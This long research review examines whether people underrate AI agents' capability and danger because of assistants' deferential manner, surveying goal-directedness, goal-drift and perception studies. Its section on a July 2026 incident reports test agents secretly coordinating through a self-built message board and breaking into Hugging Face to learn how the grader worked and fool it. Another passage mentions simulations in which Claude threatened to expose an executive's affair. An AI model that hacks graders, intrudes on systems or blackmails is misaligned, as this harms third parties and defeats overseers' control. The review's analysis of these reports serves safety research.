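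Even if heavily discounted, though, Naam's comparison and Epoch's test indicate that whether someone underestimates AI agents depends largely on the kind of work. Agents may not yet be able to replace a research analyst, but they can write and test software for hours without help.

### Ability and goal-directedness

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

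GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does everything it can scores 1, even if its best isn't very good.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but a typical reading was off by about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves that error, so a diligent model would measure repeatedly. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model's measuring skill would allow 16.2 cm, and that it actually builds 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. (These heights are invented.)

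In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the researchers occasionally replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Many estimated a block's height well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was a step towards building a tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

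A careless agent looks less able than it is, so people could underestimate a model even if its manner had no effect on them. It is unclear whether the finding still applies. Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025 and could not properly test models that reason at length before acting, because these models often made up the environment's responses.

An agent that uses its abilities fully can still work towards the wrong outcome. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from the assigned goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured it in a share-trading simulation. All the agents tested tended to drift more when the task demanded adaptation over a long period and other messages pushed against the goal. This seemed to be partly because agents increasingly copied patterns from their own history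 as it grew.

Newer models drift less from their instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation, in which an agent manages a fictional hedge fund. The agent's standing instructions tell it to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages urge it to invest in low-emission companies. Drift runs from 0 to 1 and, for a fully invested fund, equals the share of money in the wrong companies. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini showed more than minor fluctuations from zero. The other models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

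The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps and handed its history to a newer model. Several models that had not drifted on their own did so after inheriting this history. Some appeared to identify the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a related test, the goal changed partway through, and models put new money into profitable companies but kept the old investments. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift.

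Menon and colleagues also put one goal in the standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message directly afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely kept to the standing instructions, though both had held their goal under 30 steps of indirect pressure. A model that gives way to a direct request can therefore still hold its goal when nobody asks it to change. Each condition had only ten runs, and the researchers found that the results varied with the wording of the instructions.

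All these tests infer goal-directedness from behaviour, which can't show whether an agent represents a goal internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds internal evidence from a model navigating a grid to reach a target. The researchers could recover a rough map from the model's activations, showing the positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This makes it more plausible that the agent was steering towards the target, but a small grid is much simpler than an office network.

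### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very difficult cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

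Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was most surprised by the number of agents involved. Roughly 1,200 had found a way to communicate through a message board they built in shared storage. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

The agents also organised themselves. One created the board, and when its computing budget ran low, it passed its accumulated work to a new agent with more resources. The new agent assigned jobs to the others, and the group developed its own rules for managing the work, as Axios reports. Experiments by Menon and colleagues suggest that such a handover can be risky, because an agent that inherits the history of one that has drifted from its goal can drift too. It is unknown whether that happened here.

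Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could fool the grader. This was reward hacking on a large scale. How goal-directed it makes the agents depends on which goal is meant. They used their abilities badly if the goal was to solve the test honestly, but they were extremely persistent if it was to get a high score. In either case they broke into Hugging Face, though harming it does not appear to have been their aim.

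The incident does not establish how often agents behave this way. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board, but estimating their propensity to use it requires knowing how many others came across it. The test also called for hacking and covered several model variants, so it is poor evidence of how the models behind ordinary chat assistants would act on a routine task such as sorting invoices.

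This case is better evidence about how to estimate the risk from agents. OpenAI had planned for isolated agents, each with its own history and budget. The agents built the board, which gave them a shared memory and a way to delegate work. Normally, a scaffold's designers decide whether to provide these. Estimating the danger from one isolated agent and multiplying it by the number of agents would have left out these abilities.

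## How people judge capability and danger from manner

The reports on the July incident give readers direct evidence of what agents can do, but people who have only chatted with an assistant have to guess. The second step in the argument is that these people take the assistant's deference as a sign of limited ability or little danger. Psychologists know of several habits of judgment that could have this effect, and of others that would lead people to overrate AI. The evidence comes from studies of human speakers, things much simpler than a language model, and assistants that only answer questions. None of the experiments below asked people to judge an agent that works by itself for hours.

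### Hesitant speech

In 1982 the anthropologist William O'Barr described what researchers call powerless language, a style of speech he had noticed in courtroom transcripts and linked to low social status. Its main markers are hesitations ("you know"), hedges ("I guess") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). *Language power and persuasion*, by Areni and Sparks, adds excessive politeness. Audiences rate people who talk this way as less intelligent, competent and credible, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Style Versus Substance* (Sparks and Areni, 2008). In a simulated trial described in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), speakers who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative.

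Audiences presumably infer that a hesitant speaker doubts their own case. Sparks and Areni gave 118 business students either five minutes or 20 seconds to read a testimonial for a computer scanner, and concluded that how much people rely on style depends partly on how well they can take in the details. A user who skims an assistant's reply may therefore rely on its tone more than a user who checks the reasoning. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (1998) found that the effect of hedges on a speaker's authority depends on the speaker's expertise, so results for an unknown witness may not apply to an assistant that users already regard as knowledgeable.

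When an AI system hedges, people are much less likely to use that particular answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an AI's answer after various opening phrases. The rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". (The rates come in steps of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.)

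Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, turned a similar task into a trivia game. Players saw a question and only the opening words of the AI's answer. They could rely on the answer, which won points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, or say they would look the question up later, which scored nothing. If the gain and the loss are equal, relying on an answer gains points on average only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Players who passed over an answer that began "I'm not sure" were therefore making a sensible judgment about that answer, and may still have thought the system capable in general.

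Players relied on moderately confident answers, such as those beginning "I believe it's", more often when the system usually sounded unsure than when it usually sounded certain. People seem to judge a speaker's confidence against how that speaker normally sounds, so a generally modest assistant could be more convincing when it does commit to an answer.

People also give more weight to an AI's results than to its tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice.

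This mechanism has the best support of any that could make people underrate AI. But it applies only to the extent that assistants hedge, and they oblige users more consistently than they hedge.

### Warmth and competence

When people compare two individuals or groups, the warmer one tends to seem less competent, which psychologists call the compensation effect. In the similar innuendo effect, people who hear only that someone is nice suspect that the person isn't very able. People might suspect the same of a friendly AI assistant.

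Zhou and colleagues found no sign of such a trade-off in an experiment with 50 people. Two AI systems gave the same responses, except that one opened half of them with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, the greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33% and of competence by 8%, and people relied on the answers slightly more often. Even "I'm here to help", one of the most servile greetings, raised perceived competence by about 3%. The experiment doesn't test the innuendo effect, because participants also saw how confident the system was. Still, the compensation effect looks like a poor explanation for any tendency to underrate AI.

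A tentative manner doesn't always put a person at a disadvantage. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The power of powerless speech* describes research by Alison Fragale, a professor at the business school, who found that seeming warm sometimes raises a person's status more than seeming competent does.

### The feeling of being in charge

People who feel powerful may see less danger in a thing if it looks human. Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, asked 61 students to write about a time when they had power over others, or a time when someone had power over them. The students then looked at a picture of a slot machine. In one version, three small bars at the top formed two eyes and a mouth, while in the other they formed a single strip. The students' answers about the game gave a risk score from 1 to 7:

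| What the student had recalled | Machine with a face | Machine without a face |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.53 | 5.02 |
| Lacking power | 5.41 | 4.81 |

The face lowered perceived risk by 0.49 points among students who had recalled having power, and raised it by 0.60 points among the others. Kim and McGill attribute this to an illusion of control. They argue that people who feel powerful expect a humanlike thing to give way to them, as other people do, while those who feel powerless expect to be at its mercy.

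They found a similar pattern when another 84 students read about skin cancer, either in plain medical language or in a version that likened it to a crime family. Students who had recalled having power felt more control over the humanlike cancer and rated it as less serious, while the others felt less control and rated it as more serious. These experiments were small, and some of the comparisons fell just short of statistical significance, including the 0.49-point drop for the slot machine.

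In a third experiment, 79 students played a slot machine that Kim and McGill had programmed to let half of them win. Those who had recalled having power thought the machine looked more human if they won than if they lost. Something that gives powerful people what they want may therefore seem more human to them.

Users could easily feel in charge of an obliging assistant. If Kim and McGill are right, its humanlike language should then make it seem less dangerous to them, even if their opinion of its ability doesn't change.

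This is an extrapolation, though. The students' sense of power came from an unrelated memory, and the experiments do not show that an obedient machine can create it. Any feeling of control over a slot machine is also an illusion, because it pays out at random, whereas an assistant usually does follow instructions. The results also suggest that two parts of the deferential persona have opposite effects on users who feel powerful. Students who felt powerful saw more risk in the machine without a face than in the one with a face, so a humanlike servant should reassure such users and a tool-like manner should worry them. An employee whose company brings in agents without asking may feel powerless, so a humanlike agent should seem more threatening to them than a tool-like one.

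There is more direct evidence that one deferential habit, asking about preferences before giving advice, makes people less careful with AI. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Every participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan for the lock meant a two-week wait when the participant needed it within a week.

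Participants who had answered the questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also felt that the assistant understood them better, but their general trust in it was no higher.

Part of the difference in acceptance may have arisen because the recommendations took account of participants' answers, so they suited those participants better and needed fewer changes. But a better fit would not explain why people more often overlooked flaws in the parts of the plan that the questions had covered. They pointed out the flaw in 23% of those cases, against 37% when it was in a part the assistant had not asked about.

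Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether people thought the assistant was dangerous, and asking questions is only one part of deference. The assistant's questions made participants less wary, but participants also became more confident in its recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deference makes an assistant look incapable.

### Agency cues in chat and in agents

People also judge whether a thing has goals by how it behaves. A dog that wants to get past a wall will look for a way round it, whereas a rolling ball stops when it hits the wall. Finding a second route to the same end is a particularly good sign of a goal, because it is hard to explain as a fixed response to one situation.

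Chat hides most of an AI's ability to persist at a task. Suppose a user asks why a printer won't print, and the assistant suggests restarting it. That doesn't work, so the user returns to the chat and the assistant suggests reinstalling the software. The second attempt happened only because the user came back, but an agent could have made it by itself.

| Agency cue | In a chat | In an agent scaffold |
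|---|---|---|
| Starting an action unprompted | The user starts every turn | The agent chooses its next step once it has a goal |
| Persisting after a failure | The user reports the failure and asks again | The agent reads the error and tries again |
| Reaching one end by several routes | The model suggests alternatives and the user tries them | The agent switches methods |
| Changing its surroundings | Text appears on the screen | Files change, programs run and messages go out |

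A user who concludes from the waiting that the model could not pursue a goal is making a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the waiting is evidence only if this ratio differs from 1:

P(waits | can pursue goals) / P(waits | cannot pursue goals).

Any model in a chat program has to wait for the user, whether or not it is goal-directed, so the waiting tells the user nothing about its goal-directedness. A user who treats the waiting as evidence will probably underrate the model's goal-directedness, and therefore its risk. This mistake needn't affect the user's opinion of how well the model answers questions.

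This mechanism is plausible, but direct evidence for AI is thin. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws on media researcher S. Shyam Sundar's theory that people judge a machine's agency from what its interface displays and from their own interaction with it. On this theory, a chat window would give few signs of agency from either source. No experiment appears to have shown people the same model in a chat and in a scaffold and compared their judgments of its goals.

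People who use an agent may still underestimate it. A programmer who watches an agent work through several failed repairs sees many agency cues, but a manager who gives it a task in the evening and reads a one-page report the next morning sees almost none. Greater autonomy gives an agent more chances to pursue goals, but it also tends to mean that fewer people watch it work.

### Generalising from familiar tasks

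Someone who has seen an assistant write good emails has to guess what else it can do. Mao and colleagues tested a small version of this inference in July 2026 with 270 Reddit users in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that displayed an AI assistant next to a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts.

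People who saw all three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, with a standardised effect of 0.40 (0 would mean the display made no difference). The effect on perceived intelligence was only 0.13, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Giving reasons for the assistant's output didn't make the assistant seem more intelligent either.

People who saw the assistant as more versatile still tended to see it as more intelligent, with a standardised association of about 0.60. If seeing it as versatile had caused people to see it as intelligent, the extra functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, nearly twice the effect that Mao and colleagues measured. Some of the association probably reflects people's general opinion of the assistant, good or bad.

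So people can watch an assistant do more things without thinking it much smarter. This would lead them to underrate a model that can do far more than they have seen. But topic tags and a fact-check are small additions, and participants saw the assistant only once. A user who watched it finish a week's work might well revise their opinion more.

People also expect computers to be better at some subjects than others. In another of Zhou and colleagues' trivia games, players relied about 10% more on the AI for questions that involved calculation, though it expressed the same degrees of confidence in every subject. Generalising can therefore lead people to overrate AI as well as underrate it. For example, someone who has watched an agent write software may expect it to be just as good at research.

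### What pushes estimates up

Fluent writing can make an AI system look more reliable than it is. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, cite research in which people found AI-generated content more trustworthy and satisfying than advice from doctors, even when the AI was wrong. The AI's fluency is one plausible reason.

After a single encounter with the assistant, Mao and colleagues' participants rated its intelligence at 3.84 out of 5 on average, and their trust in its ability to analyse the post at 5.40 out of 7. They rated its resemblance to a person at only 2.61 out of 7. The fairly high ratings for intelligence and trust count against the claim that people think assistants are incapable. Together, the three ratings fit better with the idea that people see assistants as clever but with little will of their own, although the resemblance scale asked about seeming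 like a person or having a personality, not about pursuing goals.

Among people who thought an AI assistant equally intelligent, those who found it more humanlike were more likely to believe that it had their interests at heart (an association of 0.34), but not that it was good at its job (0.02). If this relationship is causal, humanlike design would make AI seem better-intentioned without much changing how capable it seems.

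Reani and colleagues studied perceived risk in 1,256 people who consulted a simulated financial adviser. The adviser was named "David" or given a bot code, its picture showed a man or a computer, and its tone was warm or machine-like. Tone had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, and the name had almost none. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how risky it would be to follow the adviser's investment recommendation, so they were judging the danger of losing money on bad advice, not the danger that an AI might act against them.

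Perceived humanlikeness was related to perceived risk in two opposing ways. For each extra point of humanlikeness, people's trust in the adviser's competence was 0.218 points higher, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. But when Reani and colleagues compared people with equal trust, those who found the adviser more humanlike saw 0.154 points more risk. Together these give the overall relationship:

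0.154 + 0.218 × (−0.320) = 0.084.

People who found the adviser more humanlike saw slightly more risk overall. The full six-point range of the humanlikeness scale corresponds to a difference of only about half a point in perceived risk. The part of this relationship that works through trust lowers perceived risk, and it was stronger among people who knew little about finance.

These are correlations, and people who were already inclined to trust the adviser may have been more willing to see it as human. Reani and colleagues assigned the name, picture and tone at random, but those features had no clear direct effect on trust. The study therefore gives little reason to think a company could make its AI seem much safer or much more dangerous just by making it more humanlike.

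### Which errors would grow with autonomy

The mechanisms lead to different predictions about ability and danger, and only some of them give a reason to expect the error to grow as agents become more autonomous.

| Mechanism | Perceived capability | Perceived risk | Would the error grow with autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant speech | Lower | Could rise, because people expect mistakes | No clear reason |
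| Warmth | Slightly higher | Lower, if people take warmth for goodwill | No clear reason |
| Feeling in charge | Little change | Lower | Only if the feeling outlasts the control |
| Few agency cues in chat | Little change | Lower | Yes, for people who know only chat |
| Generalising from familiar tasks | Lower or higher | Could go either way | Yes, if agents take on work unlike what people have seen |
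| Fluent language and humanlike design | Higher, mainly from fluency | Mixed | Unknown |

Of the mechanisms here, only hesitant speech and narrow experience predict that people will judge a system less capable, and narrow experience can also lead them to judge it more capable. Feeling in charge and seeing no signs of agency would instead make people think a system is less dangerous, even if they fully appreciate its skill.

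The mechanisms most likely to produce a growing error have little to do with manner, because a chat user would have the same narrow experience and see just as few agency cues if the assistant were blunt and boastful. These mechanisms would cause the failure to update described earlier without increasing the persona effect D.

Users' feeling of being in charge depends on the assistant's manner. That feeling could make D grow if it carries over from chat to an agent that works out of sight, but it could also fade as users give up control. Kim and McGill's results suggest that people who came to feel powerless would find a humanlike agent more dangerous, however polite it was.

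## Experiments on presenting AI as a tool

If people underrate AI systems because the systems come across as tools, then presenting AI as a tool should lower people's estimates of it. Researchers have mostly tested this by changing how they describe AI in a video or an article. These experiments can show whether a tool-like impression lowers people's estimates of AI's ability or danger, but not whether assistants give that impression or whether people carry it over to agents.

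### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 American adults who knew little about AI. They randomly assigned participants to watch one of three videos about language models or no video, with about 117 people in each group. Each video ran for less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. The second presented them as tools, with examples of uses and advice on writing clear requests. The third presented them as companions and likened talking to one to talking with a close friend.

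Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues statistically sorted the capacities into three groups, which were cognitive (such as remembering things), emotional (such as feeling happy) and physiological. "Having intentions" and "having free will" fell into the emotional group, although they are the closest of the 40 to goal-directedness.

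| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How humanlike the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

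The tool and machine videos did not noticeably lower the ratings. Their viewers' overall average, calculated from the published averages, was about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for people who saw no video. Given the uncertainty in these averages, the true difference could range from a fall of about 0.25 to a rise of about 0.13, which rules out a large drop but leaves a  small one possible.

The videos did affect how much people trusted the output of language models. Viewers of the tool video trusted it most (4.77 out of 7) and viewers of the companion video trusted it least (4.31). The other two groups fell in between, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the tool video raising trust and how much from the companion video lowering it.

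Viewers of the tool video also felt more in control. They averaged 5.39 when asked whether they could get language models to do what they wanted, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video. The video's advice on writing requests may explain part of this, but the machine video gave no such advice and its viewers still averaged 5.15. In Kim and McGill's slot-machine experiments, people who felt powerful saw less danger in a humanlike object, so feeling in control could affect perceived risk, but Chen and colleagues did not ask how dangerous AI seemed.

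In August 2025, nine months after the first study, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video raised ratings again. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation that contradicted the answer. For example, when asked whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, one version replied that they can and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

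The videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video, 77% after the companion video and 76% with no video. Viewers of the machine video did react more strongly when the explanation contradicted the answer. Their agreement with Theta fell from 87% to 57%, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all participants. Explaining how AI works may therefore make people more careful in a way that calling it a tool does not.

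Using Theta also affected the ratings. Among people who watched the tool video, those who used Theta before rating the models gave an average cognitive rating of 4.79, against 5.33 for those who had not yet used it. This difference is about as large as the increase the companion video produced in the first study. The lower ratings were a reasonable reaction to a system that kept contradicting itself, and they suggest that a few minutes of bad answers can influence estimates of ability as much as a video can.

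Ratings of the cognitive capacities in both studies fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, although language models improved considerably in between. Chen and colleagues sampled different people each time and screened them differently, so opinion may not have shifted. If it did, people's estimates moved in the wrong direction. The videos can't explain the drop, because both groups saw the same ones.

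### Humanlike wording and warnings of danger

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) varied only the wording of articles about AI, whereas a companion video makes explicit claims about what AI is. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each subject, the researchers edited the same articles into a humanlike version and a plain one. For example, the humanlike version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The plain version also tended to present AI as an instrument that people use, which makes it close to a tool description.

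The remaining 97 participants read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI. One extract covered Anthropic's simulations in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | the text had an effect) / P(data | it had no effect).

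They counted a factor above 3 as evidence of an effect, a factor below 1/3 as evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence that a text had no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

The text about dangers clearly changed some opinions. Readers took a more negative view of AI's impact on society, by 0.40 points on a scale with a range of four points (Bayes factor 147,324), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37).

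Humanlike wording had no such effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, they found evidence against an effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. They also cite an earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues in which humanlike wording did not affect trust in AI products.

Loss of control is the outcome closest to the risk from autonomous agents, and the evidence that humanlike wording does not affect it is weaker than the combined result suggests. The combined Bayes factor was 0.14, which means that the data were about seven times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one. The Bayes factor was 0.52 for the texts about language models alone, which is inconclusive. Most of the evidence against an effect comes from the texts about recommendation systems, which gave 0.21, but few people would expect a film recommender to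 escape human control.

The questions about loss of control also changed between the two surveys. Before reading, participants rated their agreement that AI can influence people's opinions, that people may rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. After reading, they rated more alarming statements: that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, that it may cause harm people can't control, and that people may be unable to turn it off. Agreement was lower in the second survey in every group.

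| Text | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Hou and colleagues tested the text about dangers by comparing its readers' later answers with their earlier ones. The Bayes factor for loss of control was 0.68, which is inconclusive. But this comparison probably hides an effect, because the later statements were harder to agree with. Agreement fell by 0.14 among people who read about dangers and by an average of 0.35 among those who read about language models. The text about dangers may therefore have raised concern by about 0.21 points relative to an ordinary article on language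 models, though this is a difference between averages, without a significance test.

In the same table, the subject of a text appears to have mattered more than its wording. Agreement fell 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. Humanlike wording made a difference of only about 0.12 points among people who read about language models. If this pattern is typical, people judge AI's danger mainly by what they learn about it, and a tool-like tone should make little difference to someone who has read about what agents can do.

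### Why tool-like descriptions did not lower estimates

The simplest explanation for these null results is that presenting AI as a tool does not affect how capable or dangerous people think it is. Alternatively, most people may already see AI as a tool, so being told so again can't lower their estimates further. In that case, the hypothesis about deferential assistants could still be true, since years of chatting with them might have led people to see AI this way before the experiments began.

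Chen and colleagues' results on goals fit the alternative well. The companion video raised ratings, while people who saw no video gave nearly the same ratings as those who saw the tool or machine video. Ratings of the emotional capacities, which include intentions and free will, averaged only 1.75 across all participants in the first study. The lowest possible rating was 1, so no video could have lowered the average by more than 0.75 points.

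The alternative explanation fits the ability ratings less well. Ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, which left 3.6 points of room below, yet the tool video still made no clear difference. People who see AI as a tool might give such ratings anyway, just as someone who sees a calculator as a tool would still rate it highly for doing computations. That would preserve the alternative explanation but weaken the hypothesis, because it would mean that people can regard AI as a tool without thinking it weak.

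If people already held the tool view, humanlike wording should have raised their estimates, as the companion video did. Hou and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. Their edits may have been too subtle compared with the companion video, which openly called language models "social and intelligent beings". If so, the plain wording may also have been too subtle to lower estimates.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing people who don't already see AI as a tool. Regular users of companion apps such as Replika are one possibility, though 79% of Chen and colleagues' first sample had never heard of Replika. If a tool video lowered these users' ratings but nobody else's, this would support the explanation that most people already see AI as a tool. If it lowered nobody's ratings, presenting AI as a tool probably has no effect.

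People who have never used a chat assistant would be another useful group to study. In the same sample, 62 people had heard of ChatGPT but never used it. If conversations with assistants create the tool view, these people should hold it less firmly than regular users and respond more to the tool video. A reliable comparison would require a larger sample of them.

People already saw AI as a tool, and on present evidence this is a good explanation for why their low estimates of AI's goals did not fall further. There is less reason to think that it also kept an effect on perceived ability from showing.

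### Describing an assistant as autonomous

The hypothesis also holds that the error grows with autonomy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) used a fictional assistant called Corion to test how people react when they learn that a system acts independently. In every version, Corion did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information.

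The first experiment had 254 American participants. Half read that Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. The others read that it could do both, with an example in which a cool breeze entered the room and Corion turned itself on, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat.

The description of autonomy had large effects on how people saw Corion. Pauketat and colleagues report these effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers.

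| What participants rated | Approximate rise with autonomy | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind | 28 points out of 100 | 1.47 |
| Corion's ability to sense and feel | 30 points out of 100 | 1.30 |
| Harm from AI in general | 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.28 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | No significant change | 0.12 |

Participants inferred that Corion could feel, even though the description of its autonomy did not mention feelings. Their view of the danger from AI changed much less. Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, also varied whether Corion had feelings. Autonomy again slightly raised perceived harm (converted effect sizes of roughly d = 0.24 and 0.11) but not support for bans.

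This could be an example of the failure to update described earlier, in which people notice that a system has become more autonomous but hardly raise their estimate of the risk. The experiments can't establish that, because it is unclear how much the estimate should have risen. Corion had no obvious way to do serious damage in either version. The questions about harm were also about robots and AIs in general, for example whether they may harm future generations, so someone could decide that Corion is dangerous without changing their opinion of other AIs.

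The result for bans is also of limited use. One of the three questions was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with rules for agents. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, so the result for bans may depend on the system and the question.

Corion's autonomy also differs from that of most agents now in use. Corion picked new goals for itself, whereas the agents in the Fermat run worked for more than a day on the goal that people had given them. Readers might find an assistant that abandons its job either more alarming or more charming than one that keeps working on an assigned task. Because Corion's manner stayed the same throughout, these experiments show how perceived risk responds to autonomy but don't measure the persona effect, D.

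### Changing the assistant's own manner

Experiments that vary how an assistant behaves are better evidence for or against the hypothesis than experiments that vary how AI is described. A video about AI gives viewers someone else's opinion, which they can reject. People who chat with an assistant every day form their own impression of it, and also find out how good its answers are.

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, varied deference directly. Each of their 360 participants talked about charitable giving with one of eight chatbots, which were either submissive or authoritative, optimistic or pessimistic, and emotional or rational. Genç and colleagues predicted that the authoritative style would increase donations and make people trust the chatbot more and feel closer to it.

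A chatbot's overall personality did not affect people's decisions about donating, but it did affect how they saw the chatbot. Genç and colleagues highlight that pessimistic chatbots seemed less competent and less trustworthy. This suggests that a chatbot's manner can lower people's opinion of its ability, but pessimism is different from deference. Deference might still lower perceived risk by making an assistant seem well-meaning, but this study is a poor test of that because a chatbot that discusses charity gives people little reason to think about danger.

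Flattery is another part of deference. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of an assistant in discussions of people's opinions: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the other three, by 0.71 to 0.81 points for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points for satisfaction. They evidently preferred an obliging assistant, although neither rating measures ability.

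The ordinary assistant scored about as well as the two sycophantic ones, and its respect score was within 0.1 points of theirs. Ordinary assistants may already be so obliging that people hardly notice more flattery. If so, an experiment that compares an ordinary assistant with a more deferential one could miss a real persona effect and would need a plainer assistant for comparison.

People can also notice an assistant's ability separately from its manner. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people use chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy, over more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and competence each predicted how useful people found a chatbot and how much they trusted it. Warmth also predicted how humanlike a chatbot seemed, but competence did not. An assistant's manner may therefore matter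 less to people's opinion of its ability once they have seen it work.

Some earlier research points the opposite way from the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people often attributed more human-like capabilities to robots and chatbots that behaved in human-like ways, such as by being polite. Tone may still affect judgments of accuracy. Genç and colleagues cite two studies in which an assertive tone influenced how often people thought a language model made factual errors.

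Few experiments vary how much an AI does unprompted. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes one that varied a workplace AI's competence and initiative. Participants saw the AI more as a teammate when it took less initiative, calling it "cooperative" and "supportive". This effect was stronger when the AI was competent. Participants called a competent AI that took a lot of initiative "dominant and assertive". An incompetent AI that kept taking the initiative seemed less like a superior, partly because it was often wrong.

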